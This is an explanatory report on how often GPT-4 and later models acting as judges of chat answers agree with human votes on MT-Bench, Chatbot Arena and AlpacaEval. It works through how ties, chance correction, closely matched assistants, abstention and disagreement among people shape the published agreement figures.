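# How reliably GPT-4 judges chat assistants, and whether abstaining makes it more reliable

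## How GPT-4 judges chat assistants and how agreement is counted

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. OpenAI released it in March 2023. Within months, researchers were using it to compare two chat assistants' answers to the same question and pick the better one, a task previously done by people. A model used this way is called a judge. Its verdicts are useful only if they mostly match the ones people would give, so researchers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with human raters. In selective judging, a later idea, the judge abstains from comparisons where its confidence is low, with the aim of making its remaining verdicts match people's more often.

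### Why chat answers have no answer key

Most older tests of language models came with an answer key. A typical one is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in which a short script compares the letter the model picked with the correct one. No script can grade a travel blog post about Hawaii that way. Researchers in translation and summarization had long scored texts by their word overlap with a reference text, but two good travel posts may share few phrases. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) go further in *Chatbot Arena* and say that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is sometimes unattainable.

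Tests with an answer key also missed much of what users cared about. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a model without any training as an assistant, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Their MMLU scores were fairly close, at 47.0 for LLaMA and 52.1 for Vicuna, but Vicuna gave a clearly better answer when the researchers added an open-ended follow-up to a multiple-choice question. The original question was about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, and the follow-up asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated a phrase about the money supply three times, while Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

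People can make that judgment, but they are slow and cost money. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions, or a dollar each. GPT-4 was far cheaper. On Chiang and colleagues' website, the average prompt was 95 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the average answer 269. A prompt, two answers and the judging instructions therefore come to about 900 tokens, and a verdict with a brief explanation adds perhaps 150. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the original GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, so a verdict costs just under four cents.

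Zheng and colleagues expected GPT-4 to share human preferences because developers train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that people preferred in earlier comparisons. This training doesn't guarantee that GPT-4 will agree with people, so they checked its judgments against human votes.

### Three ways of asking for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, GPT-4 receives the question and both answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. Zheng and colleagues' prompt tells it to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must compare the answers in a short explanation before giving a verdict, and must not be swayed by their order, their length or the assistants' names. The last line of the reply gives the verdict as a single letter in a fixed format, with A or B for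 the better answer and C for a tie, and a script extracts only that letter.

Many of the questions have a follow-up. When the researchers split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 could mix up who had said what. In one case a user asked for a concrete plan for "your second example", and GPT-4 marked an assistant down for not using the *other* assistant's second example. Putting both complete conversations into one prompt greatly reduced these errors.

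In single answer grading, GPT-4 sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins a pairwise comparison, and equal scores count as a tie. Grading many assistants this way takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. For each question, six assistants need 6 grades instead of 15 comparisons, and thirty need 30 instead of 435. But grading is less precise, since two answers of slightly different quality can both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

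Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt for questions that have one, mostly in mathematics and reasoning. Zheng and colleagues got this solution by having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the assistants' answers. The reference can therefore be wrong, since GPT-4 wrote it.

GPT-4's verdict sometimes depends on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each pairwise comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, and recorded a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdict flipped with the order (an inconsistent verdict), they recorded a tie.

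### Where the human verdicts come from

Nearly everything known about GPT-4's agreement with people on chat answers rests on two collections of human votes, or on descendants of them.

MT-Bench is a small, controlled benchmark for which Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six assistants, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, answered all the questions. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 questions, for about 3,000 votes in all. Zheng and colleagues call the raters experts, meaning more skilled than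 the average online crowd worker, but did not match them to questions in their own fields.

The raters worked under conditions close to GPT-4's. They read nearly the same instructions, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly, and could look at a reference solution for some math and reasoning questions. They could skip up to five questions. A rater whose vote differed from GPT-4's then saw GPT-4's explanation, with a question about whether it was reasonable, and could change the vote.

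Chatbot Arena, the large, uncontrolled source of human votes, is a free public website that the research group LMSYS opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then picks a winner, declares a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose to have visitors compare pairs rather than score answers because they saw no way to get thousands of strangers to use the same grading scale. The site had about 30,000 votes after its first month, 240,000 from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and over 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of its rankings. To test GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 single-turn votes from the first 30,000. These 3,000 votes came from 2,114 different internet addresses.

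On MT-Bench, several people often voted on the same pair of answers, so the votes can be used to measure how well people agree with each other. An Arena vote is one visitor's opinion of two answers to a prompt the visitor wrote, and nobody else voted on them. If GPT-4 disagrees with that vote, the data don't show whether other people would have sided with GPT-4 or the visitor.

Arena visitors who click "both are bad" are making an absolute judgment, and people's standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that named a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.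 Researchers commonly count "both are bad" votes as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did when they trained a small judge on Arena votes. An agreement figure that includes ties may therefore depend on when people voted, even with the same judge and assistants. Figures based only on votes for a winner should be less affected.

### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one from each group being compared, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. If three people vote A, A and B on a question and GPT-4 chooses A, GPT-4 agrees with two of the three and scores 2/3. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so the people score 1/3 among themselves. Other studies first reduce the human votes to the majority verdict, which would give GPT-4 a score of 1 on this question. "Agreement with people"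 can therefore mean agreement with any one person or with the majority, and it is easier for a good judge to match the majority.

Ties make a bigger difference. For example, GPT-4 and one person might judge the same ten comparisons. They pick the same winner in five and opposite winners in one. Both call a tie in another, and only one of them calls a tie in each of the remaining three.

- With ties counted as a verdict of their own, they agree on 6 of 10, or 60%.
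- Without ties, the four comparisons on which either said tie drop out, and they agree on 5 of 6, or 83%.

The judge is the same in both lines. Excluding ties has about as large an effect on real data. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agrees with the raters 66% of the time with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. The well-known "over 80%" figure excludes ties.

The count without ties also leaves out GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts, since these are counted as ties. In effect, GPT-4 has already abstained on the comparisons where its verdict depended on the order of the answers. But the count also leaves out every comparison that the person called a tie, and these can't be identified without the person's verdict. So the 85% is not the agreement one would get by running GPT-4 on new comparisons and keeping its consistent verdicts.

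### Correcting for chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time, and the fewer verdicts there are to choose from, the more often they will. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. To calculate $p_e$, one multiplies the shares of cases in which each rater gives a particular verdict, then adds these products across all possible verdicts.

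With two verdicts that both raters use equally often, $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. An agreement of 85% then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70.$$

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, get the same result for two obstetricians who agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart-rate traces, if chance agreement is calculated as if each doctor tossed a fair coin. One doctor calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Using those shares instead of the coin's 50% raises $p_e$ to 0.52 and lowers kappa to 0.69.

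With three verdicts (A, B and tie) in equal use, $p_e$ is three times $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3}$, or one third. An agreement of 66% gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.49.$$

GPT-4 and the raters agree less often when "neither is better" is among the possible verdicts. This is not just because a third option makes them less likely to match by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement is still 0.49 with ties, compared with 0.70 without them.

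Kappa can be sensitive to the assumption that raters use each verdict equally often. If both raters chose A nine times in ten and B otherwise, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. In pairwise comparisons, unequal use of A and B is rarely a problem if the experimenter shuffles which assistant comes first, but the share of ties is less predictable. Krippendorff's alpha, which some studies report instead, works in much the same way, but it pools the raters' shares of each verdict before computing chance agreement and adds a correction for small samples.

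### Abstention and coverage

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) formally defines selective judging. The judge produces a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The verdict stands if the score reaches a chosen threshold; otherwise the judge abstains. Coverage is the share of all comparisons on which a verdict stands.

Suppose a judge faces 100 comparisons and would agree with people on 78 if it had to answer them all. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it answers 60, so coverage is 60%. Of those 60 verdicts, 54 match the human ones, so agreement on the answered subset is 90%. The judge's verdicts are the same as before, and agreement is higher only because it abstains on 40 comparisons where it would have agreed with people 24 times, or 60%. Those 40 must now go to a person or another judge, or be left without a verdict. Raising the threshold usually increases agreement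 but reduces coverage. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the confidence scores separate the 78 verdicts that match people's from the 22 that do not.

### Which GPT-4

"GPT-4" refers to a family of models, and an agreement figure for one does not automatically hold for another. OpenAI sells access under general names such as gpt-4, which can point to different versions over time, and under dated snapshots, which stay fixed. Zheng and colleagues used the March 2023 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, for their published examples and warn that later versions may not reproduce them. Jung and colleagues use "GPT-4" to mean GPT-4-turbo, a later and cheaper model. Studies after theirs often use GPT-4o.

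OpenAI has shut down most of them. Its *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates up to October 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI listed only two full-size GPT-4o snapshots as still available.

| Snapshot | Family | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | original GPT-4 | shut down 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | original GPT-4 | shutdown set for 23 October 2026; no longer listed |
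| gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview | GPT-4-turbo | shut down 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | GPT-4-turbo | shutdown set for 23 October 2026; no longer listed |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | GPT-4o | shutdown set for 23 October 2026; no longer listed |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | GPT-4o | available until 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Everyone else can no longer repeat the 2023 experiments exactly. The MT-Bench questions and human votes are public, so anyone can run a new judge on the same test and compare its score with GPT-4's published one. But nobody can use the ordinary service to give the old judge a new prompt or to get a confidence score that the original researchers did not save. A threshold tuned on GPT-4-turbo's scores also has to be reset for its replacement, using new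 or existing human labels, because the replacement's scores may run higher or lower.

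## GPT-4's verdicts compared with human votes

In tests from 2023, GPT-4 and people picked the same winner in 85% to 87% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie. With ties included, their verdicts matched in only about 65% of comparisons. Later tests, most of which made the judge pick a winner every time, found 63% to 78% agreement for GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. These results differ mainly because the tests counted different comparisons and because some used more closely matched assistants than others.

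### Agreement in the 2023 tests

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with the human votes on MT-Bench and in their sample of Chatbot Arena votes. They measured agreement once with ties, counting GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts as ties, and once without. Random verdicts would agree with the human votes 33% of the time with ties and 50% without.

| Human votes | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of votes in the count without ties |
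|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 64% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 | 65% |
| Chatbot Arena | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 | 63% |

When GPT-4 graded each answer separately, it agreed with human votes about as often as it did when comparing pairs, if ties are excluded: 85% of the time on both Arena and the first turn of MT-Bench. With ties included, agreement fell to 60% on both, partly because GPT-4 often gave two answers the same grade. On the first turn of MT-Bench, its grades and pairwise verdicts favored the same answer in 97% of the cases where both favored one, but they matched in only 70% of all cases, mostly because one favored an answer where the other was a tie.

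Zheng and colleagues also voted, and GPT-4 agreed with them more often than with the other raters. Excluding ties, it matched 92% of their 201 votes on the first turn and 88% of their 205 votes on the second. They had written the questions and the judging instructions, so their criteria may have been closer to those in GPT-4's prompt.

When MT-Bench raters saw GPT-4's explanation for a verdict that differed from their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may therefore help people judge better. This is weak evidence, since the raters didn't see an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict. Persuasion is unlikely to explain GPT-4's high agreement with people, though, because agreement is just as high among Arena visitors, who never saw its verdicts.

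### The votes behind the 85%

On the first turn of MT-Bench, the count without ties leaves out 484 of the 1,343 votes. In these, the person or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4's verdict flipped when the answers swapped places.

The two published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about 32% of the 484 votes left out. Agreement of 66% on 1,343 votes means about 886 matching verdicts, and 85% of 859 means about 730. The difference, 156, is the number of left-out votes where neither GPT-4 nor the person named a winner. In the other 328, only one of them did. The same calculation for Arena gives about 24% agreement on 1,122 votes.

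It is also possible to separate the human ties from GPT-4's. For two raters, let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the shares of comparisons where each names no winner. Let $n$ be the share where both name a winner and $b$ the share where neither does. Then

$$t_1 + t_2 = (1 - n) + b,$$

because adding up the two raters' ties counts the shared ones twice. For GPT-4 and the Arena visitors, $n$ is 0.634 and $b$ is 0.088, so their tie shares add up to 0.454. The sum is 0.603 for the visitors and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and 0.527 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Solving the three equations gives tie shares of about 26% for the visitors, 19% for GPT-4 and 34% for GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, gives the same share for the visitors and 38% for Claude-v1.

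The table below uses these shares to show what each judge did on the roughly 2,250 votes where an Arena visitor named a winner. The first three columns are estimates from rounded figures and could be off by a point or two.

| Judge | Same winner | Opposite winner | No winner | Published agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 11% | 14% | 87% |
| GPT-4, grading each answer | 69% | 12% | 19% | 85% |
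| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 12% | 30% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 | 55% | 10% | 35% | 84% |

All the judges contradict the visitors about equally often, but GPT-4 names a winner more often and usually agrees with them on the additional comparisons. The published figure without ties leaves out most of this advantage because it ignores the "no winner" column. GPT-3.5's 83% and Claude-v1's 84% are based on only about half of the roughly 3,060 votes (1,567 and 1,475, respectively). Zheng and colleagues note this and attribute it to GPT-4's weaker position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affects its verdicts less.

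A much smaller model can reach the same figure. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes and tested it on the same sample as GPT-4. It agreed with the visitors 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 56.8% when they were included. Agreeing 85% of the time without ties is therefore not enough to show that a judge is as good as GPT-4.

Newer models also show a gap between the two counts, though a smaller one of about 15 points. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on chatbots for emotional support, reports how often three recent models agree with each other as judges. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agree 66% of the time with ties and 82% without. Agreement between the other two pairs rises from 71% to 86% and from 76% to 91% when ties are excluded.

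### When the judge has to pick a winner

Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on 5,200 Arena comparisons, using a prompt that allows only A or B as a verdict. Without abstention, it agreed with the human vote 77.8% of the time. Running it five times with different example votes in the prompt and combining the results raised agreement only to 78.5%. That is well below the 87% that GPT-4 reached on Arena in 2023, and both figures are based on too many votes for chance to explain the difference.

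Both can be right, because the 87% leaves out comparisons that GPT-4 found hard. As an illustration, suppose a judge picks the human winner 87% of the time on three quarters of the comparisons and guesses on the rest:

$$0.75 \times 0.87 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.78$$

Assuming that the judge guesses is realistic when its verdict depends entirely on the order of the answers. If the judge always prefers the first answer and the experimenter shuffles the order, a single verdict is right half the time.

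But the figure of three quarters was chosen to make the example work. By the estimates above, GPT-4 named a winner in about 86% of the comparisons where the visitor did. If it guessed on the other 14%, its overall agreement would be about 82%. The forced choice would then explain around half of the gap between 87% and 78%, and other differences between the two tests would account for the remaining four points or so.

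One difference is the model. Jung and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo, a later version than the one Zheng and colleagues used. Another is the prompt. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to compare the answers in a short explanation before giving its verdict, while Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to predict which answer an annotator had preferred and to reply with only the verdict. Jung and colleagues also included example votes in their prompt, but these are a less likely cause, because GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues added examples of good judgments to their own prompt. The third difference is the sample of comparisons, which can matter a good deal.

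### Closely matched assistants

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement between GPT-4 and human voters separately for each pair of assistants, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% for assistants with similar win rates and rose as the difference in win rates grew, reaching nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

A single agreement figure therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. MT-Bench has many easy ones because some of its assistants are much better than others. Depending on the category of question, GPT-4 won between 49% and 77% of its comparisons, while LLaMA-13B won between 2% and 15%.

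For example, suppose a judge agrees with people on 75% of close comparisons and 95% of lopsided ones. If half of the comparisons are close, its overall agreement is 85%. If four fifths are close, the same judge's overall agreement is 79%.

Something similar may have happened on Arena. Chiang and colleagues describe how the site began to pair models of similar strength more often. This made its rankings more precise for the same number of votes, but made the average comparison harder to judge. If the 5,200 comparisons in Jung and colleagues' test include more close pairs than the 2023 sample, that alone could account for the remaining four points.

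The 70% also matters more in practice than the overall average, because developers are more likely to need a judge to compare a new version of their own model with the last one than to compare models as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. When the difference is small, GPT-4's individual verdicts are much less reliable than "over 80%" suggests.

### AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

A second line of research had found lower agreement from the start. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace human votes with model verdicts when testing methods for training assistants. They selected 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the questions in a qualification test. The workers saw two answers to an instruction and had to pick one, with no option to call a tie.

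Dubois and colleagues measured how often raters matched the majority vote of three workers. Another worker matched it 66% of the time. A pool of 13 simulated raters, made from several OpenAI models and prompts, matched it 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt 68%.

*AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark that grew out of this work, has a longer list of results on about 650 instructions, each with votes from four workers. To score the workers, its developers set aside one of the four votes and check whether it matches the majority of the other three. They repeat this for each vote and average the results. They score the automatic judges against the same majorities of three.

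| Rater | Agreement with the majority of three people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, *AlpacaEval*'s own prompt | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.1% |
| GPT-4, *AlpacaFarm* prompt | 66.4% |
| One person | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, prompt from LMSYS (the group behind Arena) | 65.3% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 62.2% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% |

GPT-4 does about as well as a person here, as it did on MT-Bench, but both score far lower than the 2023 headline figure. This is partly because ties weren't allowed, so close comparisons were counted, and partly because the assistants were well matched. Dubois and colleagues compared each answer with one from a reference model about as good as the models they were training. When people voted, most of those models won between 38% and 55% of their comparisons.

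The prompt also matters, as the three GPT-4 rows in the table differ by up to about four points. But with only 650 instructions, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

A rule that picks the longer answer reaches 62.2% agreement with the crowdworkers, seven points below the best GPT-4 prompt and five points above ChatGPT. The crowdworkers preferred longer answers, so a judge with the same preference can score well above 50% without assessing the answers' content. *AlpacaEval* warns that crowdworkers often favor style over factual accuracy, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee that a judge picks the more accurate answer.

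Length also predicts differences between human and model verdicts on Arena, according to *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025). For GPT-4-turbo, it is the strongest predictor among the answer features listed, followed by how creative or engaging the answer is and its use of bold text. The same three features stand out for all seven judges in the study, including GPT-4.1.

Jung and colleagues report a somewhat higher figure for GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval data, about 72%. They used only comparisons where the human votes weren't tied, which probably excludes those where the four workers split two against two. In *AlpacaEval*'s own calculation, every judge scores exactly 50% on an even split, because setting aside one vote at a time makes each answer the majority choice in two cases out of four. If a fifth of all comparisons were even splits, a judge with 72% agreement on the others would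 score about 68% overall, which is GPT-4-turbo's score in the table.

### When people call a tie and the judge doesn't

Jung and colleagues found GPT-4-turbo's lowest agreement with human labels, 63.2%, on Auto-J, a curated set of comparisons for testing judges. They suggest the score may be low because Auto-J, unlike their other datasets, includes ties among the human labels.

Ties alone could explain why GPT-4-turbo agreed with human labels less often on Auto-J (63.2%) than on Arena, even if it was just as good at picking winners. The prompt that Jung and colleagues print for chat answers offers only A or B. If they used it unchanged on Auto-J, GPT-4-turbo was wrong whenever the human label was a tie. A judge that agrees with people on 78% of the other comparisons would then agree on only 63% overall if 19% of the labels were ties.

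A judge that is allowed to call ties may still rarely do so. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, with human votes from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for assistants that search the web and cite their sources. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to call a tie if both answers drew on the same sources and gave nearly identical information. GPT-4.1 did so in only 4.25% of 5,103 comparisons. People called ties in about 32%, counting both ordinary ties (20.5%) and "both are bad" votes (11.4%).

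In the 3,475 comparisons where the person named a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one 2,298 times (66%) and the opposite one 1,102 times (32%), and called a tie in the remaining 75. Agreement is 68% without ties, far below the 87% of 2023. Including ties lowers it to roughly 48%, because GPT-4.1 called only about 217 ties in all, and no more than about 142 of them can match the 1,628 human ones.

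The procedure explains some of the difference from 2023. Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, while Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues asked only once, with the answers in random order. A verdict that would have changed if the answers were swapped therefore counted as a win for one assistant, often the wrong one. But the procedure can't explain the whole difference, because even if GPT-4 had guessed whenever it failed to name a winner in 2023, it would have contradicted the Arena visitors in only about 18% of the comparisons where they named one, while GPT-4.1 contradicted them in 32%.

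The comparisons on Search Arena may be harder to judge. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried a different method, in which GPT-4.1 lists the facts a good answer should contain and counts how many each answer includes. When both this method and the user picked a winner, they agreed about 70% of the time, hardly more often than the GPT-4.1 judge and the user did. Some prompts also don't make clear what the user wants. One was just "Potatoes". One assistant wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other about varieties and ways of cooking them. The user preferred the second answer and the fact-counting method scored the first higher, but nothing in the prompt indicated which the user would like better.

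### Agreement on MT-Bench after correcting for chance

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used the 761 comparisons from the original MT-Bench data that had at least two human votes, and counted ties as a separate verdict. For each judge they calculated accuracy, which is how often the judge matches the majority of the human votes, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Their version of alpha treats a tie as halfway between the two possible winners, so two verdicts for opposite winners count as a larger disagreement than a verdict for one winner and a tie.

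| Compared with human votes | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 82.7% | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 0.426 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller, distilled version) | 66.8% | 0.385 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 0.239 |

GPT-4's accuracy of 67.1% is in line with the 67% and 68% agreement with the human majority that Zheng and colleagues had already reported for the two turns, with ties included. Its alpha of 0.396 is clearly better than chance but only about half of the 0.8 that researchers commonly ask of a reliable measurement. The human raters also fall well short of 0.8.

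People's large lead over GPT-4 in accuracy is probably inflated, because a person's own vote helps decide the majority unless the researchers exclude it. Zheng and colleagues did not exclude it, and they got 81% and 83% for people, very close to the 82.7% here. Alpha is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on a majority vote, and GPT-4's alpha is only 0.08 lower than people's.

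Comparing a judge with a label pooled from several people, but comparing those people only with one another, makes the judge look too good. On a software task in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.24 higher than the raters' agreement with one another. The difference fell to 0.07 when GPT-4 was compared with individual raters instead.

The table also shows that GPT-4 is no longer an especially strong judge on its own benchmark. Qwen3-32B, an open model released in 2025 and small enough to run on a single large graphics card, scores higher on both measures, even though its verdicts vary from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each open model three times with the same prompt and settings, and Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. They took GPT-4's verdicts from the published dataset, which has one per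 comparison, so their results don't show how much GPT-4's verdicts would have varied.

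## How far disagreement among people limits any judge's score

When people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them. On MT-Bench, when two people each picked a winner, they picked the same one 81% of the time. A judge that always gave the most popular verdict would therefore agree with individual raters 81% to 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of that range. Much stronger models from 2026 score about the same. This suggests that most of the remaining disagreement on MT-Bench comes from differences among people rather than mistakes by the judge. On questions with a right answer, though, GPT-4o makes many mistakes that newer models avoid.

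### How often people agree

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often two people gave the same verdict on an MT-Bench comparison.

| Human votes | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |

Most of this disagreement is about whether the answers tied. The figures imply that when two people gave different verdicts, one of them called a tie about 65% of the time, and they picked opposite winners the other 35%. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that when five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, 63% of their disagreements were between one person who called a tie and another who picked a winner. When two of them both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if the two answers win equally often.

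People disagree more about whether one answer is clearly better than about which one is better. This depends partly on the instructions, since Zheng and colleagues asked their raters to use the tie button sparingly and other researchers may not have.

Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained experts scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for right. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement on MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between models' answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. MT-Bench falls between the two, with an alpha of about 0.48 when ties count.

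### The highest score a judge could reach

A simple calculation turns the 81% into a ceiling for judges. Suppose that in every comparison each rater picks the more popular answer with the same probability $q$, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree if both pick it or both pick the other one:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.81$$

This gives $q = 0.89$. A perfect judge, meaning one that always picks the more popular answer, would then agree with a single rater 89% of the time. If GPT-4 picks the more popular answer with probability $g$, its agreement with a single rater is

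$$gq + (1-g)(1-q) = 0.85,$$

so $g = 0.94$. On these assumptions, GPT-4 sides with the majority more often than one person does, and its score is only four points below the maximum.

But some comparisons are harder than others, as GPT-4's lower agreement on closely matched assistants suggests. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The judge's performance closely followed how much the people agreed.

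Unequal difficulty lowers the ceiling. Suppose people are unanimous on 58% of comparisons and split 65 to 35 on the other 42%. Two people still agree 81% of the time:

$$0.58 + 0.42 \times (0.65^2 + 0.35^2) = 0.81$$

A perfect judge, however, now scores

$$0.58 + 0.42 \times 0.65 = 0.85.$$

That is GPT-4's actual score. The published figures are therefore consistent with GPT-4 disagreeing with the majority verdict 6% of the time or never disagreeing with it.

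Since two people agree on 81% of comparisons, a perfect judge, which always picks the more popular answer, would agree with one person on between 81% and 89% of them. Let $x$ be the popular answer's lead in a comparison, so that a 65-to-35 split gives $x = 0.30$. Two people then agree with probability $(1+x^2)/2$, and a perfect judge agrees with one person with probability $(1+x)/2$. Human agreement of 81% means that $x^2$ averages 0.62. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, its average must be between 0.62 and $\sqrt{0.62} = 0.79$, which gives the range above. The ceiling would be as low as 81% only if people were unanimous on 62% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

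On AlpacaEval, the same reasoning leaves more room for judge error. One person matched the majority of three others 65.7% of the time, which puts the ceiling on any judge's score between 66% and 83%. GPT-4's best score was 69%.

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority of the human votes. Without ties, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time, not 94%, while individual people matched it 90% of the time on the first turn and 91% on the second. These figures seem to contradict the calculation, but most of the majorities rest on too few votes to test it. Of about 1,630 comparisons over the two turns, Haldar and Hockenmaier found only 761 with at least two votes, so in roughly half of the comparisons the "majority" was one person.

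Adding a second person's vote doesn't reduce the effect of disagreement on a judge's score. Zheng and colleagues count an even split as half an agreement, so a judge's score against a two-person majority is exactly its average score against the two people. People's own 90% agreement with the majority is also what one would expect from two voters. If they agree 81% of the time and each gets half credit for a split, each matches the majority in $0.81 + 0.19/2$, or about 90%, of cases. Testing a judge against a meaningful majority would need many votes on every comparison.

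The calculation also treats the popular answer as the right one. If most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a longer but less accurate answer, a judge that also makes it will score higher than one that doesn't. Models can also share mistakes. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 each agreed with raters 85% of the time when ties were excluded. If each therefore matched the majority 94% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other about 90% of the time, but they agreed 94% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because comparisons in which both models pick a winner are easier than average.

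In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight model judges predicted human preferences less well than a single small model trained on such preferences. This is further evidence that model judges share errors, so agreement among several of them is only weak evidence that they are right about what people prefer.

### Did GPT-4 persuade the raters?

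When MT-Bench raters saw a GPT-4 verdict that disagreed with their own vote, they were willing to change the vote in 34% of cases. In another 41% they called the verdict reasonable but kept their vote, and in 25% they called it wrong.

Many of the third of raters who changed sides may simply have noticed a mistake. By the equal-difficulty calculation above, when GPT-4 and a rater name different winners, the rater is in the minority about two thirds of the time. If every such rater had changed sides after a second look, the share would have been about 67%, twice the actual figure. If most disagreements are instead close calls, some raters might change their minds just from reading the answers again.

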